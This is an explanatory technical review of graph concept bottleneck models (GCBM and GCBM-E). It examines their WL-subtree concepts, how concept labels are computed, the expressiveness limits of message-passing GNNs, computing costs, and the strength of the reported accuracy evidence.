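
| Graphs of class 0 with the subtree | Graphs of class 1 with the subtree | Information gain (bits) |
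|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The second row shows a weakness of the measure in small datasets. A subtree that occurs in only two graphs ranks above the 3-to-1 subtree if both graphs belong to the same class, and two graphs picked at random from these eight have a 43% chance of sharing a class. With hundreds of graphs the problem mostly disappears, because a subtree found in only two of them would have a gain of about 0.01 bits or less.

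Information gain is the same as the mutual information between the subtree and the class. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, describe how to estimate it from a table of frequencies and note that this gets harder as the number of possible values grows. Recording only whether the subtree is present gives the smallest such table, while ranking by exact counts would need a row for every count that occurs.

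The ranking scores each subtree separately. Guyon and Elisseeff report a common criticism of such rankings, that they select redundant variables, and WL-subtrees seem especially prone to this. For example, if a double ring is typical of one class, the subtrees rooted at its atoms, one per atom at each height, tend to occur in the same molecules and get similar ranks. Several of the 64 places may then go to subtrees that describe the same ring system from different atoms.

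Redundancy does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Guyon and Elisseeff show that averaging n equally informative variables reduces noise by a factor of √n if their noise is independent, and that perfectly correlated variables add nothing. But redundancy makes the weights harder to interpret. If two concepts always have the same score, weights of 0.4 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.2 and 0.2, but a person reading the second pair would conclude that the first substructure matters half as much.

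The published pseudocode ranks the subtrees on the whole labelled dataset, but the experiments use ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. If the ranking includes the test graphs, the choice of concepts depends on the same classes that the model later has to predict, and the test accuracy will be somewhat too high. Ranking the subtrees again within each training set would avoid this.

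It is unclear how much the ranking contributes, because a version of GCBM-E with randomly chosen concepts was only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points less accurate on four datasets.

### Concept labels from counts

A graph now has a list of counts for each height, with one entry for every subtree in the vocabulary. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) calls this list a colour histogram. The older graph kernels used these histograms directly. They measured the similarity of two graphs by counting the node pairs, one node from each graph, that have the same label, and summing the counts over all rounds.

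GCBM instead compares each histogram with the individual concepts. It represents concept j by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in position j and zeros everywhere else. The concept label is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Because the concept vector has only one nonzero entry, the formula reduces to

label of concept j = count of j / √(sum of the squares of all counts).

For a graph with subtree counts (3, 4, 0), the denominator is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the labels are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. If the third subtree instead occurs 12 times, the denominator rises to √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13.

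| Subtree | Count before | Label before | Count after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.23 |
| Second | 4 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.92 |

The first two labels fall by more than half, although the counts of these two subtrees haven't changed. A label therefore measures a subtree's share of the graph. (The squares of the labels add up to 1, so this share isn't a percentage.) Doubling every count, as in a graph made of two copies of the original, leaves all the labels unchanged.

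The two small molecules show the same effect. Each has exactly one oxygen next to a carbon. In the ring, where the subtree counts are 2, 1 and 1, this subtree's label is 1/√6, or 0.41. In the chain, where four different subtrees occur once each, its label is 0.50.

The denominator appears to cover the whole vocabulary, including the subtrees that the ranking discarded. Niu and colleagues give the computational complexity of the labels as n × M × |V|, where n is the number of graphs, M the number of selected concepts and |V| the size of the vocabulary. This is consistent with vectors that have one entry per subtree in the vocabulary. If so, a change in a part of the molecule that no concept describes can still raise or lower every concept label. In a molecule with 36 atoms whose subtrees are all different, each subtree present has a label of 1/√36, or 0.17. If one subtree instead occurs 20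 times and 16 others occur once, the labels of those 16 drop to 0.05.

After the division, a label is still zero exactly when the subtree is absent, so a person with the exact labels can tell which concepts are present. But the linear layer receives the network's estimates, and an estimate of 0.05 could mean either a rare subtree or a small error.

### Concept labels from a language model

GCBM-E replaces the counts with learned vectors. It treats each subtree as a word and, for each height, lists the subtrees of all the nodes in a graph as a sentence. A molecule with 30 atoms therefore gives a 30-word sentence for height 1, another for height 2, and so on. The words are sorted, so adjacent words need not belong to bonded atoms. The information about the graph's structure is in the individual words, each of which encodes a whole neighbourhood.

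Niu and colleagues train a small version of BERT on these sentences. BERT is a Transformer language model that computes a vector for each word from all the words in the sentence. This version has four layers with four attention heads each, and its vectors have 64 numbers. Training hides 15% of the words at random, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Training doesn't use the graphs' classes, and three passes through the data are enough. The selected concepts of each height also form their own sentence, from which the model computes vectors for the concepts.

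A graph's vector is the sum of the vectors of its words. The concept label is the similarity between the graph's vector and the concept's vector. GCBM computes the label the same way, but with counts and one-hot vectors instead of dense vectors.

Niu and colleagues give three reasons for the change. One-hot vectors treat any two concepts as unrelated, even if they nearly always occur together. They represent a subtree the same way whatever the rest of the graph looks like. They are also very long and almost all zeros, which makes learning harder. GCBM-E was on average 1.0% more accurate. It also softens the all-or-nothing matching, since two subtrees that appear in similar surroundings can have similar vectors.

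The price is that the label no longer has a simple relation to the graph. In the following invented example, three subtrees have fixed vectors: P is (1, 0), Q is (0.8, 0.6) and R is (0, 1). P and Q are similar, with a cosine of 0.8. (A real BERT vector would also vary with the sentence.)

| Graph | Contains | Sum of vectors | Label for P in GCBM | Label for P in GCBM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three Q, one R | (2.4, 2.8) | 0 | 0.65 |
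| 2 | one P, three R | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Graph 1 does not contain P, but its label for P is twice as high as that of graph 2, which does. This may well improve accuracy if P and Q have the same chemical effect. But someone who sees a score of 0.65 for "purine ring" will probably think the molecule has a purine ring, when here the score means that it has a substructure whose vector points in a similar direction. A score of zero no longer means that the substructure is absent, either. Checking a GCBM-E label also requires the trained language model, whereas anyone can check a GCBM label by counting.

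Niu and colleagues intervene on GCBM by manually editing the concept scores of misclassified graphs. For GCBM-E, they keep the scores unchanged and change the weights of the linear layer.

### The network and its loss

The model's body is a GIN with four layers of 64 hidden units each. Each layer has a residual connection, a shortcut from its input to its output. Niu and colleagues select 64 concepts for each layer, or 256 in total if there is one height per layer. Separate trainable weights set the importance of each height. If these weights multiply the scores before the linear layer, a concept's weight must be interpreted together with the weight of its height.

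Joint training minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = classification error + λ_c × concept error + λ_r × sparsity penalty.

The classification error is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. Training to reduce it adjusts both the GIN and the linear layer, so it can also change the concept scores.

The concept error is the mean squared difference between the predicted scores and the concept labels. It is the only term that ties a score to the substructure it is named after.

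The sparsity penalty acts only on the weights of the linear layer and has no direct effect on how the GIN computes the scores.

In tests on four datasets, accuracy fell when Niu and colleagues reduced λ_c or λ_r, and fell further when they lowered the maximum subtree height.

A small concept error in GCBM does not prove that the network has learned to recognise anything. The squares of all labels for one height add up to 1, so the squares of the 64 selected labels add up to at most 1. A network that predicts zero for every concept in every graph would therefore have a mean squared error of at most 1/64, or 0.016. By comparison, a model that guesses between two classes has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so λ_c has to be large for the second term to have much influence. A better check of what the network has learned would compare the error for each concept with the error of always predicting that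 concept's average.

The GIN also has to do more than recognise substructures, because each label is a count divided by a number that depends on every other subtree in the graph. Summing node vectors is a natural way to obtain the count, but a network that identifies a purine ring perfectly still has to estimate how varied the rest of the molecule is.

At test time the model needs no concept labels, because the GIN predicts them. GCBM could instead use exact labels, since a short program can count the subtrees in any new graph. Koh and colleagues did not have this option, because they could not ask a radiologist to grade every new x-ray. A linear classifier on the exact labels would need no neural network and would show how much the GIN adds. Niu and colleagues include the GIN because they want to find out how GNNs combine substructures, which they could not learn from a classifier without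 a GNN.

### Computing cost

Listing the subtrees takes little computation on molecules. Shervashidze and colleagues give a running time proportional to h × m for h rounds on a graph with m edges, while Niu and colleagues say the computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes. These estimates scale similarly for molecules because each atom has few bonds, but in a dense social network the edges can far outnumber the nodes.

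The times that Niu and colleagues report for MUTAG, a small dataset of molecules, and COLLAB, a large dataset of social networks, differ enormously.

| | MUTAG | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the subtrees | 4.4 seconds | 4.7 hours |
| Computing information gain | 0.7 seconds | 41 minutes |
| Training the language model (GCBM-E only) | 7.3 seconds | 11.0 hours |
| All preprocessing for GCBM-E | 12.4 seconds | 16.4 hours |
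| Training GCBM | 178 seconds | 26.7 hours |
| Training GCBM-E | 199 seconds | 29.5 hours |

Preprocessing takes about 4,800 times as long on COLLAB as on MUTAG, while training GCBM takes about 540 times as long. The language model takes the most time. Its running time grows with the square of the sentence length, and a sentence has one word for every node in the graph.

Niu and colleagues conclude that their models train more efficiently than comparable GNNs. Their training times evidently leave out preprocessing, since GCBM-E needs only 2.8 hours more than GCBM on COLLAB, far less than the 11 hours for the language model. With preprocessing included, GCBM takes about 32 hours on COLLAB and GCBM-E about 46, compared with about 30 for GRDL, one of the ordinary GNNs in the comparison. On MUTAG, the totals are about 183 seconds for GCBM, 211 for GCBM-E and 196 for GRDL.

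Training an ordinary GIN on COLLAB took 35 hours, longer than training a GCBM that contains a GIN and has more to compute. The most likely explanation is that Niu and colleagues ran the GIN in a different software library from all the other networks.

### What the linear layer can express

The linear layer applies a soft rule, in which each class's total is the weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. (One of the proofs by Niu and colleagues describes the classifier as a layer with a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Their formula for the class totals has no ReLU, and the following argument relies on that formula.)

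With two classes, only the difference between the totals matters. To see which rules such a layer can represent, suppose the scores are presence indicators, so a is 1 if the graph contains substructure A and 0 if not, and likewise for b and c. The model predicts class 1 when the sum is positive.

| Rule for class 1 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| A or B | a + b − 0.5 |
| A and B | a + b − 1.5 |
| A but not B | a − b − 0.5 |
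| At least two of A, B and C | a + b + c − 1.5 |

The layer can thus represent many hard rules as well as soft ones. In each rule, finding concept A in a graph either always raises the total for class 1 or always lowers it, by the same amount whatever else the graph contains.

"Exactly one of A and B" breaks this pattern, because A should count towards class 1 when B is absent and against it when B is present. Let w and v be the weights of A and B, and let t be the constant. A graph with only A must have a positive sum, so w + t > 0, and a graph with only B must too, so v + t > 0. Adding these gives w + v + 2t > 0. A graph with neither must not have a positive sum, so t ≤ 0, and the same holds for a graph with both, so w + v + t ≤ 0. Adding these gives w + v + 2t ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result, so no choice of w, v and t satisfies all four conditions.

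In GCBM, a rule like this can get lost even before training. Suppose that of eight graphs, two contain only A, two only B, two both and two neither, and that class 1 consists of the graphs with exactly one of them. A and B then each occur in two graphs of each class, so both have an information gain of zero and rank at the bottom, although together they determine the class completely. Guyon and Elisseeff give a similar example of a variable that is useless by itself but useful together with others. Tuv, Borisov and colleagues (2009) note that filters, which score variables before any model exists, may overlook the value that one variable has in the presence of others.

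For features that depend on each other, Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding conjunctions or products. A further concept ab, which is 1 if both substructures are present, would solve the problem, since a + b − 2ab − 0.5 is positive if exactly one of the two is present and negative otherwise. The combination then has its own visible weight. But the 64 concepts at a single height already form 2,016 pairs. A small multi-layer network in place of the linear layer could also represent the rule, but it would lose the single weight per concept that makes the linear layer readable.

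Tall subtrees already represent some conjunctions. If substructures A and B are close together, one subtree of height 3 or 4 may cover enough of both to act as a concept for "A next to B". No single subtree of that height covers enough of both when the two groups are at opposite ends of a molecule.

The whole model can fit patterns that its last layer alone cannot, because the GIN computes every score from the entire graph. Suppose the GIN predicts scores for A and B of 0.5 and 0 for a graph with only A, 0 and 0.5 for one with only B, and 0.2 and 0.2 for one with both. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.45, the linear layer now correctly predicts class 1 only for graphs with exactly one of the two substructures. The layer's weights would show that both substructures count in favour of class 1, but not that they cancel each other out, because that happens inside the GIN, when it lowers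 both scores.

Training can favor such a shift because the classification error also shapes the scores, and only the concept error penalizes it. The count-based labels contain such an interaction by design. When a graph gains many copies of B, the label for A decreases, so a network that predicts its labels perfectly will give A less influence in graphs with many copies of B. The linear layer's weights show how the model combines its scores, but how it combines substructures depends on what the GIN computes from the graph.

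## Can the network detect the substructure that the explanation shows?

Whether the network can detect the substructure depends on the dataset. Niu and colleagues illustrate two of their main concepts with drawings of molecules that show a purine or pteridine ring in red. Each drawing is based on a WL-subtree, but no single WL-subtree contains enough information to establish that a ring is present.

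The cause is message passing itself. *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each node aggregates what arrives from its neighbours without tracking where the information originated. A node's own vector may travel around a ring and return to it, but the node can't distinguish it from the vector of another node with the same label.

### A ring and two triangles

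The standard example compares a ring of six nodes with two separate triangles. In both graphs, all nodes have the same label and every node has two neighbours. Every node therefore unfolds into the same tree, in which each level has twice as many positions as the one above.

| | Six-node ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and edges | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Different subtrees at each height | 1 | 1 |
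| Count of that subtree | 6 | 6 |
| Its concept label in GCBM | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of node values after 0, 1 and 2 rounds of simple addition | 6, 18, 54 | 6, 18, 54 |
| Different nodes among the 7 positions of a height-2 subtree | 5 | 3 |
| Triangles | 0 | 2 |

Only the last two rows differ, and the WL label contains neither of these numbers. A GIN gives both graphs the same output whatever its weights are, because every node receives the same messages in every round. GCBM-E can't tell the graphs apart either, because its language model receives the same sentence for both, one word repeated six times. Adding layers doesn't help. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that the limit comes from the architecture, not its depth.

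GCBM's count-based labels lose even more information because they ignore the size of the graph. A single triangle also has a concept label of 1, the same as the six-node ring. A GIN could distinguish these two graphs, because its sums would be 3 and 6, but the concept error trains it to give them the same scores.

### Two molecules with the same subtrees

The two triangles are an odd case because they form a disconnected graph. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives an example with two real molecules, decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin consists of two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl consists of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Their carbon atoms fall into the same three groups.

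| Carbon | Number in each molecule | Carbon neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 2 | the other junction, two near carbons |
| Near | 4 | one junction, one far carbon |
| Far | 4 | one near carbon, one far carbon |

Since the table is the same for both molecules, each round of the WL test gives them the same labels. Including the hydrogens doesn't change this, because in both molecules each junction carbon has one hydrogen and every other carbon has two. If decalin and bicyclopentyl belonged to different classes, no choice of weights would let an ordinary GNN classify both correctly.

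A GNN that sums over nodes can still count the independent rings in a connected graph. It can compute the number of edges and the number of nodes, and the number of independent rings equals edges minus nodes plus one. For decalin and bicyclopentyl, this gives 11 − 10 + 1 = 2. The network can therefore determine that each molecule has two rings, but not whether those rings have five or six members.

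### What message passing can express

Logic gives a more general description of these limits. Graded modal logic describes a node through its label and its neighbours. Its formulas can use NOT, AND and "at least k neighbours satisfy the following formula". For example, "exactly two carbon neighbours" becomes "at least two carbon neighbours AND NOT at least three". Every WL-subtree corresponds to a formula whose nesting depth equals the subtree's height. A formula can't refer back to an earlier node, so it can't express "the neighbour of my neighbour is also my neighbour".

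Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that an ordinary GNN can express a node property definable in first-order logic exactly when graded modal logic can also define it (summarised in Hauke and Wałęga, 2025, *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*). First-order logic is the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". "Node x is in a triangle" is a first-order property: there are nodes y and z such that x is linked to y, y to z, and z to x. But defining it requires naming three nodes at once, and no formula of graded modal logic is equivalent to it, so no ordinary GNN can express it.

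Barceló and colleagues also studied networks in which every node receives a summary of the whole graph in each round. These can express everything in C², the part of first-order logic that uses only two variables but may count. Whether they can express more remained open for five years, until Hauke and Wałęga found a network that does. It checks whether the edges of a directed graph put its nodes in a strict order, from first to last. The usual definition of such an order needs three variables, because it requires that if a precedes b and b precedes c, then a precedes c. But if every pair of nodes has an edge, the network only has to check that no two nodes have the same number of outgoing edges, which it can do by counting.

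This result doesn't help with rings in molecules. C² separates exactly the same pairs of graphs as the WL test, and the new example doesn't let a GNN separate any more pairs. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) also proves that the advantage disappears when the number of neighbours is bounded, as it is for atoms. The first-order properties that a GNN can express are then those of graded modal logic plus statements such as "at least k nodes in the graph satisfy this formula".

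How a network aggregates messages also affects which substructures it can detect. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2025) studies networks that count identical messages only up to some number k. If k is 1, as with max aggregation, a network can express whether some neighbour has a property but not how many do. That is enough for Georgiev and colleagues' concept "has a visited neighbour". Networks with larger k match graded modal logic in what they can express.

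GIN sums its messages without a limit, so it can also make comparisons that first-order logic can't express. Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a person in a social network who has at least one musician friend and at most a third of whose friends play the tuba. They define a logic of linear inequalities over such counts and prove that it matches one class of summing GNNs exactly. An algorithm can decide whether a network in this class accepts the same nodes as a given formula. The class requires whole-number weights and a particular activation function, so it doesn't include the GIN in GCBM. Like graded modal logic, this logic can count neighbours with a property but can't express that a path has returned to a node it already visited.

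### Counting substructures

*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) examines the limits of counting and distinguishes between counting a pattern as a subgraph and as an induced subgraph. A subgraph is any selection of nodes and of edges between them, while an induced subgraph must include every edge between the selected nodes. For example, a triangle contains three paths of three nodes as subgraphs, but none as an induced subgraph, because the edge between the path's two ends must be included.

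| | Six-node ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Three-node paths, as subgraphs | 6 | 6 |
| Three-node paths, as induced subgraphs | 6 | 0 |
| Triangles, counted either way | 0 | 2 |

A GNN can obtain the first row but neither of the others. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that message-passing networks can count star-shaped subgraphs, which consist of a centre and some of its neighbours, but can't count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. For subgraphs in graphs without labels, they cite a proof by Arvind and colleagues that the WL test can count only stars and pairs of separate edges.

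Here, "can't count" means that some pair of graphs has different counts but always gets the same output. A given dataset may contain no such pairs, and Chen and colleagues note that the WL test distinguishes almost all pairs of graphs. If it distinguishes all the molecules in a dataset, some GNN can correctly detect whether each one contains a purine ring. The theory doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, or that the network will be right about new molecules.

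### From a subtree to a drawing of a purine ring

Niu and colleagues draw a WL-subtree by finding its nodes in the original molecule and extracting those atoms and their bonds. If the atoms form a ring in the molecule, the drawing shows a closed ring. The closed ring comes from the molecule rather than the subtree, and another molecule may have the same subtree without the ring.

Nonane, for instance, is an open chain of nine carbon atoms. Its middle carbon has the same subtree of height 4 as every carbon in cyclohexane, a six-membered ring, and GCBM's network has only four layers, so it cannot distinguish these carbons. The same subtree would appear as a ring if mapped back to cyclohexane and as a chain if mapped back to nonane.

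The nitrogen atoms in purine make such coincidences less likely, but they can't exclude them. Purine has nine ring atoms, five carbons and four nitrogens, and two of the carbons belong to both rings. Leaving out the hydrogens, the subtree of height 3 at one of these shared carbons has 28 positions. A branched molecule of 12 atoms with no rings at all can have the same subtree at its central carbon. It needs three branches:

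- N–C–N
- another N–C–N
- a carbon that carries both C–N and N–C.

The same construction works for any WL-subtree. It adds a separate copy of an atom each time the unfolding reaches that atom by a new route, so the resulting graph has no rings.

Even all the subtrees together can't always show whether a molecule contains a particular substructure. Suppose we cut the same bond in the six-membered ring of each of two purine molecules and join the loose ends crosswise. This makes a single molecule with 18 ring atoms, in which a 12-membered ring replaces the two six-membered rings. It contains no purine, but every atom still has the same kinds of neighbours, so a GNN can't distinguish it from two separate purines. In GCBM, the new molecule also has the same concept labels as a single purine.

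Both lookalikes would be unusual compounds. In a collection of similar drug-like molecules, every molecule with the subtree may well have the purine ring, in which case "purine ring" safely describes the subtree within that dataset. A subtree is more likely to match only one ring if it has a distinctive arrangement of nitrogen, oxygen or other elements. Rings made only of carbon are riskier to name, because chains and rings of other sizes easily have the same subtrees. Social networks without node labels have nothing like element types to help tell substructures apart.

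The drawing and the concept differ in two more ways. Niu and colleagues define graphs with labelled nodes but unlabelled edges, so the graphs don't distinguish single from double bonds. Unless hydrogens are included as nodes, purine has the same graph as a version with extra hydrogen atoms and no double bonds. The concept can also miss some purine rings, because WL-subtrees must match exactly.

Niu and colleagues support the names with drawings of sample molecules. A short program could provide stronger evidence by measuring both kinds of error in DHFR. It would calculate what share of the molecules with the subtree contain a purine ring, and what share of the molecules with a purine ring have the subtree. If both shares were close to 100%, the name would describe the concept label well for these molecules. The network's scores and the labels in GCBM-E would need a separate check.

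### Adding ring information to the input

The simplest remedy is to add ring information to the node labels before message passing starts. *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features* (2022) notes that the WL test can start from an initial labelling. If each carbon's label includes the size of its smallest ring, decalin starts with ten carbons labelled 6 and bicyclopentyl with ten labelled 5, so the test separates them immediately. In GCBM, the ring sizes would also become part of every subtree, so a concept could specify "a carbon in a six-membered ring".

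Several other features separate the same pair of molecules.

- The number of closed walks, which are routes along bonds that end where they began. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) observes that these numbers differ for some lengths. Decalin has no closed walks of length 5, while bicyclopentyl has 20, one for each of the ten ring atoms in each direction.
- Edge-girth, which *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines for each edge as the length of the shortest cycle through it, together with the number of cycles of that length. In decalin, the shared bond has the values 6 and 2 and all other bonds have 6 and 1. In bicyclopentyl, the ring bonds have 5 and 1, and the bond between the rings isn't in any cycle.
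- Edge betweenness, a measure of how many shortest paths use an edge. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) uses it to detect the bond between the rings of bicyclopentyl, which every path from one ring to the other must cross.

*Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (2022) argues that features of this kind are useful because a message-passing network can't learn them from the graph structure alone. But edge-girth adds nothing when every edge of a graph has the same values, and MOLTOP can't distinguish some pairs of molecules in which every atom has three neighbours.

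Precomputed features also have drawbacks for a bottleneck. More detailed labels split the vocabulary into more and rarer subtrees, whose information gain is harder to estimate. The designer has to decide in advance which ring properties might matter. If the network receives ring sizes as input, the experiment also no longer tests whether an ordinary GNN could have found the rings.

With random features, there is no need to choose ring properties in advance. If each node starts with its own random number, the network can detect when that number comes back around a ring. However, a molecule's concept scores could then vary slightly from one run to the next, which is awkward if people are supposed to read them.

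### More expressive networks

A different approach is to change the network. *Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes GNNs that pass messages between groups of k nodes instead of single nodes. These networks can count any pattern of up to k nodes, because the initial label of each group describes all the edges within it. For a pattern the size of purine, this guarantee requires groups of nine. A molecule with 30 atoms has 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, ordered groups of nine, which is far too many to process. Smaller groups might be enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

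Examining each node's surroundings separately takes less computation. Chen and colleagues propose Local Relational Pooling, which applies a powerful model to the neighbourhood of every node and then combines the results. In experiments on random graphs, it could count both subgraphs and induced subgraphs, and it learns from the data which substructures matter.

Counting larger rings remains harder even for networks of this type. *On The Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* (2025) compares how well several of them predict substructure counts for each node in 5,000 synthetic graphs. GNN-AK+, a network that processes the subgraph around each node, had a normalised error of 0.0004 for triangles and 0.0238 for six-node cycles. The best version of the paper's own network, HOD-GNN, had errors of 0.0008 and 0.0222. These errors are all small, but those for larger cycles are the relevant ones for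 drug molecules, whose rings typically have five or six atoms.

### Concepts that the backbone cannot compute

Niu and colleagues say their framework accepts any GNN as the backbone and any graph substructure as a concept. The training procedure allows any such combination, but some can't work properly. For example, a chemist could replace the WL-subtrees with a list of real rings and compute exact concept labels with a standard substructure search. The drawings would then show exactly what each label means, but the GIN would be unable to predict the labels correctly for some molecules.

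Suppose the concept is "contains a triangle" and the data consist of the six-node ring and the two triangles. The labels are 0 and 1, but the GIN must give both graphs the same score. The lowest possible mean squared error is 0.25, at a score of 0.5, however long the GIN is trained.

Real datasets rarely produce such an obvious failure, because the network can usually predict the concept from a correlated feature. If nearly all the rings in a dataset have six members, a GIN can predict the number of six-membered rings by computing bonds − atoms + 1. Its concept error would be low, but it would predict two six-membered rings for bicyclopentyl, which has none. A low error on molecules like those in the dataset therefore doesn't show that the network detects the concept it is trained to predict.

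WL-subtrees avoid this mismatch, which is a good reason to choose them. A GIN with enough layers can compute every WL-subtree, so it can in principle learn the labels. However, these concepts are harder to describe in chemical terms.

A weaker backbone can bring the mismatch back. When Niu and colleagues replaced the GIN in GCBM-E with a graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a kind of weighted average over neighbours, accuracy on MUTAG fell from 93.6% to 87.7%. On three other datasets it fell by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points. These drops would be expected if the GCN computed the concepts less well, but classification accuracy alone doesn't show whether the concept scores got worse.

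The network may also detect substructures that the explanation cannot show. Niu and colleagues plan to try more advanced backbones such as graph Transformers, some of which can detect ring sizes, but a bottleneck made of WL-subtrees has no concept for ring size. If ring size helps predict the class, joint training may push that information into the scores of other concepts.

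## What did the substructure bottleneck reveal, and how good is the evidence?

Niu and colleagues report that GCBMs classify graphs accurately, that their concepts match known chemistry and annotated substructures, and that edits to the linear layer correct wrong predictions. The classification results make it plausible that the bottleneck reduces accuracy little, if at all. The other experiments show less about the trained network than the preprint claims, and one of them doesn't involve the network.

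As of October 2026, the preprint seems to have no peer-reviewed version and no independent replication. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, an article in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that is easy to mistake for a published version, presents an image-classification method by Xu and colleagues. Niu and colleagues have put their code in an anonymous online repository, so other researchers could try to reproduce the results.

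### Accuracy on ten datasets

Five of the ten datasets contain small molecules, one contains proteins and four contain social networks. Each figure below is the average accuracy, in percent, over the ten folds of cross-validation.

| Dataset | Type | GCBM | GCBM-E | GRDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | molecules | 93.5 | 93.6 | 92.1 |
| PTC-MR | molecules | 68.5 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| BZR | molecules | 89.7 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
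| COX2 | molecules | 84.3 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| DHFR | molecules | 85.7 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| PROTEINS | proteins | 75.3 | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| IMDB-B | social | 74.2 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| IMDB-M | social | 52.5 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| COLLAB | social | 82.4 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| DBLP_v1 | social | 86.2 | 87.6 | 86.2 |
| Average | | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

GRDL, from *Graph Classification via Reference Distribution Learning* (Wang and Fan, 2024), is one of the strongest ordinary GNNs in the comparison. It treats a graph's node vectors as a distribution, without pooling them, and chooses the class whose learned reference distribution is most similar.

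Niu and colleagues count GCBM-E among the top two methods on eight datasets and first on six, but its average is only 0.2 percentage points above GRDL's. The main reason is the PROTEINS dataset, where they describe GCBM-E as lagging only slightly although it is 5.8 points behind, or about 65 of the 1,113 proteins.

Many of the competitors' figures seem to come from Wang and Fan's paper rather than from new runs. On the seven datasets the two papers share, the accuracies and standard deviations for GRDL, two graph Transformers and two pooling methods all match to the last decimal. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely. Niu and colleagues must have run at least GRDL, since they report its training time, but they apparently kept the published accuracies.

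Researchers often reuse published results this way, but the models then differ in tuning as well as design. Niu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose GCBM's learning rate, dropout rate and four other settings, while the competing methods had their default settings. They mention no separate validation set. If the search compared settings by their accuracy on the test folds, GCBM's figures are somewhat too high.

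### How large is the lead over GIN?

GIN is the most relevant comparison because GCBM contains a GIN. On MUTAG, GCBM-E's accuracy is 93.6% (standard deviation 4.0) and GIN's is 89.4% (standard deviation 5.6). The GIN figure is the one in the original 2018 GIN paper. Published GIN results for other datasets vary.

| Dataset | Graphs | GIN in the original paper | GIN in Wang and Fan | GCBM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
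| MUTAG | 188 | 89.4 ± 5.6 | 89.4 ± 5.6 | 93.6 ± 4.0 |
| PTC-MR | 344 | 64.6 ± 7.0 | 64.6 ± 7.0 | 70.6 ± 5.4 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 76.8 ± 2.7 |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 75.1 ± 5.1 | 64.3 ± 3.1 | 75.4 ± 4.3 |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 52.3 ± 2.8 | 50.9 ± 1.7 | 53.1 ± 2.4 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 80.2 ± 1.9 | 79.3 ± 1.7 | 82.8 ± 1.4 |

On IMDB-B, GCBM-E beats GIN by either 11.1 points or 0.3 points, depending on whose GIN result one uses. The original GIN figures may be a little high, because the GIN researchers chose the best training epoch using the same folds on which they reported accuracy.

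GCBM-E's lead of 4.2 points over GIN on MUTAG amounts to about eight molecules. Each test fold contains only 18 or 19 molecules, so one molecule changes a fold's accuracy by more than 5 points. If the folds were independent, the standard error of each average would be its standard deviation divided by √10, or 1.3 points for GCBM-E and 1.8 for GIN. The lead would then be about 1.9 times the standard error of the difference, which is borderline evidence. The real uncertainty is greater because the training sets of different folds overlap heavily.

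GCBM-E is at least as accurate as GIN on all six datasets, so these results show no sign of the accuracy loss that Koh and colleagues saw on bird photographs. The comparison can't isolate the bottleneck's effect on accuracy, because GCBM also has residual connections, more tuning and an extra training signal from the concept labels. That would require training the same GIN body with and without the bottleneck, using the same tuning.

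All three variants in the preprint keep the bottleneck and change something else. One replaces the Transformer with GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.7 points on four datasets, about as little as when concepts were chosen at random. Niu and colleagues conclude that every key component contributes significantly, but they report no significance test, and the GloVe variant's standard deviations range from 2.1 to 4.2 points.

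### Two datasets with a rare class

PC-3 and MCF-7 are large collections of molecules tested against cancer cells. Only a small share of the molecules are active, so a model that always predicts "inactive" would have high accuracy. Niu and colleagues therefore use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random active molecule gets a higher score than a random inactive one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

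| | PC-3 | MCF-7 |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 84.6 ± 1.4 | 80.6 ± 1.5 |
| GRDL | 85.1 ± 1.6 | 81.4 ± 1.3 |
| GCBM-E | 88.8 ± 1.7 | 86.2 ± 1.3 |

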